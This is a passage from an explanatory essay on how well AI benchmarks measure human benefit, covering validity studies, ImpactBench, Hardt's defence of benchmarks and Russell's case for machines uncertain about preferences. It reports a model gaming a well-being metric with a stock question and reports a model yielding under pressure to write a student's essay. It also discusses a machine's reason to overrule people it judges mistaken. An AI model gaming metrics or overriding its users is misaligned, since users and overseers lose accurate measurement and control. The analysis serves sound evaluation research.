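- argue explicitly that the score measures what it should.

Bean and colleagues apply these to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but want more clarity when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. Models also did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in their training data.

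Two reviewers who coded the same paper for the review agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the review left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. A more important limit for human benefit is that its recommendations are about measuring a model's abilities properly. Benchmark makers who follow them would justify a benchmark's relevance to real applications, but would not have to show that anyone does better when the score goes up. A medical exam could follow all eight recommendations and still not predict what happens when a worried person asks a chatbot about a headache.

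Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested validity using scores instead of papers. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped eight benchmarks because the models' scores hardly differed or answer formats had distorted the results. They then checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked models similarly and whether benchmarks for different concepts ranked them differently.

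For bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content, the correlations between safety benchmarks were frequently close to zero or negative, so a model that scores as safer than its rivals on one test may score as less safe on another. By contrast, reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another, which makes it doubtful that the two kinds measure separate things.

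Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format (such as multiple choice, or free answers graded by another model) was about twice as strong a predictor that two tests would rank models similarly as measuring the same concept was.

BBQ, a benchmark for bias, includes questions about ambiguous situations. For example, one question might describe a man and a woman going to the gym together and ask which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it is bad at reasoning. In one comparison, models' rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. Companies often report this score as their only measure of bias when they release a model. A developer could therefore announce progress on bias after improving only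 the model's reasoning, and job applicants whose CVs the model screens might be treated no more fairly.

Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety tests are badly made. Safety may consist of several qualities that don't increase together. For example, models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, and researchers created a separate kind of test to measure that. General ability may also raise scores on every capability test, which would make reasoning and knowledge hard to separate even if the tests of both were sound.

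### Scoring models on human flourishing

In October 2026, a team led by researchers at MIT, the University of Southern California and Berkeley released ImpactBench, a benchmark built to measure human benefit, which win rate and loss do not measure. The paper *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) explicitly states what it counts as benefit, drawing on several theories of well-being, including one that considers autonomy, competence and close relationships to be basic psychological needs. In effect, it uses a list of goods, sorted into psychological, physical and social areas. The paper accepts that no final list is possible and invites doctors, teachers and others to propose additions.

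Each item on the list leads to metrics, which are specific things a model might do in a conversation. Of the 809 metrics, 460 are desirable behaviours, such as encouraging users to think through their own reasons, and 349 are undesirable, such as excessive flattery. A language model writes three scenarios for each metric, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, plays the user for up to six turns and tries to get the tested model to fail. GPT-5.6 Luna then judges from the conversation whether the behaviour occurred. Testing ten models this way takes 48,540 conversations.

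The table gives the average pass rates. A higher figure is better in both columns.

| Area | Showed desirable behaviour (%) | Avoided undesirable behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 68.7 | 53.1 |
| Privacy and security | 80.6 | 72.8 |
| Physical health | 72.9 | 34.9 |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0 | 43.9 |
| Learning and skills | 45.9 | 16.3 |

In one conversation that contributed to the low figures for learning, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas. Under pressure, it supplied the thesis, the outline and then the whole essay, though it later refused to invent references. Most benchmarks score a single reply, so they would not have measured this change in the model's behavior.

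MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes these conversations as stress tests, so the figures don't mean that chatbots harm learning in five conversations out of six. Experts judged that the simulated user put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71 per cent of the conversations they sampled. The tests also used models without the learning modes that some products offer, such as the Guided Learning feature from the Sierra Leone trial.

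The team checked its scores more thoroughly than most benchmark makers do. Its own experts agreed with the judge's verdict 80.5 per cent of the time, disagreed 6.9 per cent of the time, and were otherwise unsure. A panel of 19 outside experts reviewed 18 of the metrics, and on the four that several people rated, the majority agreed with the judge in 83 per cent of cases. But the panel considered the example conversations an adequate test of the metric in only 61 per cent of assessments. Experts agreed with each other least about whether a model had supported a user's learning, which is a problem because the models did worst on learning.

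The two models with the highest overall scores, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, are from the same family as the judge, and Luna judged its own conversations. Models used as judges are known to favour their own output, so these scores may be inflated, though the two models may also simply be better. The ranking also depends on how much weight each contributing benchmark gets. Grok 4.6 avoids undesirable behaviour slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 5 if every conversation counts equally (64.3 per cent to 63.6), but slightly less often if every benchmark counts equally (58.6 per cent to 59.3).

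The largest gap, which the paper acknowledges, is that no human users took part in the conversations, so ImpactBench is itself a proxy. A model that passes a metric for supporting autonomy has not been shown to make anyone more autonomous. Of the six conditions, ImpactBench does well on stating an account of benefit and looking for harms, but nobody has yet tested whether higher scores go with better outcomes, or whether raising the scores would improve outcomes.

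That test will become urgent if developers start training on the scores, as the paper suggests they could. A model passes one of the metrics by inviting the user to weigh the options, so it could learn to give its recommendation and then add "But what matters most to you?" The pass rate would rise, but users might keep following the recommendations without weighing the options.

In *ChatBench*, researchers put 396 benchmark questions to two models alone, to people alone and to people working with the models, collecting 7,336 conversations between people and models. The accuracy of a model alone did not predict the accuracy of people using it. But training a simulated user on some of the real conversations improved its estimates for new questions, raising the correlation by more than 20 points. ImpactBench's simulated users could be trained and tested the same way to start filling in the missing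 evidence, with outcomes such as later test results in place of correct answers.

### Have flawed benchmarks worked anyway?

AI has improved enormously while researchers relied on measures with these flaws, so the criticism may seem to prove too much. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes this argument in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." He accepts all the standard complaints, that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming, carry biases and transfer poorly to the real world, but argues that competition over benchmarks has been the main way the field advances.

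His explanation is that models' rankings carry over to new data much better than their scores do. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was the leading test of image recognition in the 2010s, and part of the task was telling dog breeds apart. A model's accuracy on ImageNet was a poor guide to its accuracy on other pictures, even similar ones, but the better of two models on ImageNet was usually the better one elsewhere. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from messy web material, making it as unlike ImageNet as they could. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

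An imperfect measure can still be useful, because a developer choosing between two designs only needs to know which is better. A benchmark that ranks designs correctly can therefore guide research well for years, even if nobody should take its percentages literally. Benchmarks can also show that a line of research is a dead end. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that in 1987 the first speech benchmark from the US defence research agency showed that leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods.

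However, ranking two systems can't show whether people should use either. In the Oxford trial of medical advice, people did at least as well with whatever they normally used at home as with the three chatbots, and a ranking of the chatbots would not have revealed this. The evidence that benchmarks "worked" also comes from hindsight, with no parallel field that did without them for comparison, and "worked" here means that they helped produce more capable systems.

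Hardt doubts that model rankings will remain as stable as they were. Language models train on huge, unknown parts of the internet, so a worse model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. He thinks researchers can correct for this by giving every model the same practice material before the test. The problems with combining many tasks into one ranking are harder to fix. The ranking works like an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates, and adding a few weak models can change the order of the leaders. Once models surpass the people who grade them, using other models as graders helps little. Even the best statistical correction then helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

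When a high score brings customers and investment, commercial pressure can also distort a benchmark's rankings, a problem that didn't arise with ImageNet's dog breeds. Branford and Kraft point to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI created with OpenAI's funding. Neither company disclosed the funding until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a striking score on the test, and only a verbal agreement prevented OpenAI from training on the problems. Branford and Kraft also quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. These two cases don't show how common such practices are.

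### A machine that doesn't know what people want

Even with better measures, a person still writes down an objective and a machine pursues it. Russell proposes instead a machine whose purpose is to satisfy people's preferences, but which starts out uncertain what these are and treats people's behaviour as evidence about them.

Suppose a tutoring program could show a student the full solution to a problem. This is worth 10 points to her if she has finished and wants to check her work, and −10 if she still wants to solve it herself. The program thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she has finished. Asking her is a small nuisance, worth −1. If she will answer correctly, the expected values are

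show it now: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

ask first: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5

do nothing: 0

so the program asks. It can also learn by watching. Say that students who are still solving a problem are typing 90 per cent of the time, and those who have finished only 20 per cent. If she is typing, the chance that she has finished drops from 60 per cent to 25, and showing the solution now has an expected value of −5. A program with a fixed belief that students want solutions would never ask and would ignore the typing. Russell argues that the same reasoning gives an uncertain machine a motive to let people correct it or switch it off, since their objection is evidence that it was about to do something they don't want.

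The calculation depends on her knowing what is good for her. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 5 − 10e, so once she is wrong more than 30 per cent of the time, the program does better to act on its own guess and show the solution. A machine that estimates that people's judgement is poor therefore has a reason to overrule them, even though that estimate may be wrong.

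*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, raises a deeper objection. It argues that preferences don't adequately represent what people value. People often work out their preferences from their values and reasons as they go, and some goods may be impossible to compare on a single scale. A person torn between a career abroad and an ageing parent may have no number for each that a machine could discover.

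What people want also differs from what is good for them. A nurse who works through the night for a patient does what she wants, though it leaves her somewhat worse off. A tired student may want to see the solution but learn less from seeing it. A program that perfectly learned what students wanted in the moment could do the same harm as unrestricted GPT-4 did in the experiment by Bastani and colleagues.

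Russell can partly answer this, because he means preferences about how one's whole future goes, not just the next minute. The student also wants to pass her exam, and a good machine would take that into account. Preferences in this sense are much closer to welfare, but they are harder for the machine to learn, because it observes a student clicking on a solution and has to infer from such clicks how she would want the next ten years to go.

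Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that AI systems follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected would agree on. Standards of good teaching, for example, sometimes require a tutor to withhold a solution even when the student asks for it. Agreeing on such standards would be difficult where parents, teachers and students want different things. An AI tutor could also meet the agreed standards in every conversation without teaching students much, and people would discover this only when the students took an exam without its help.
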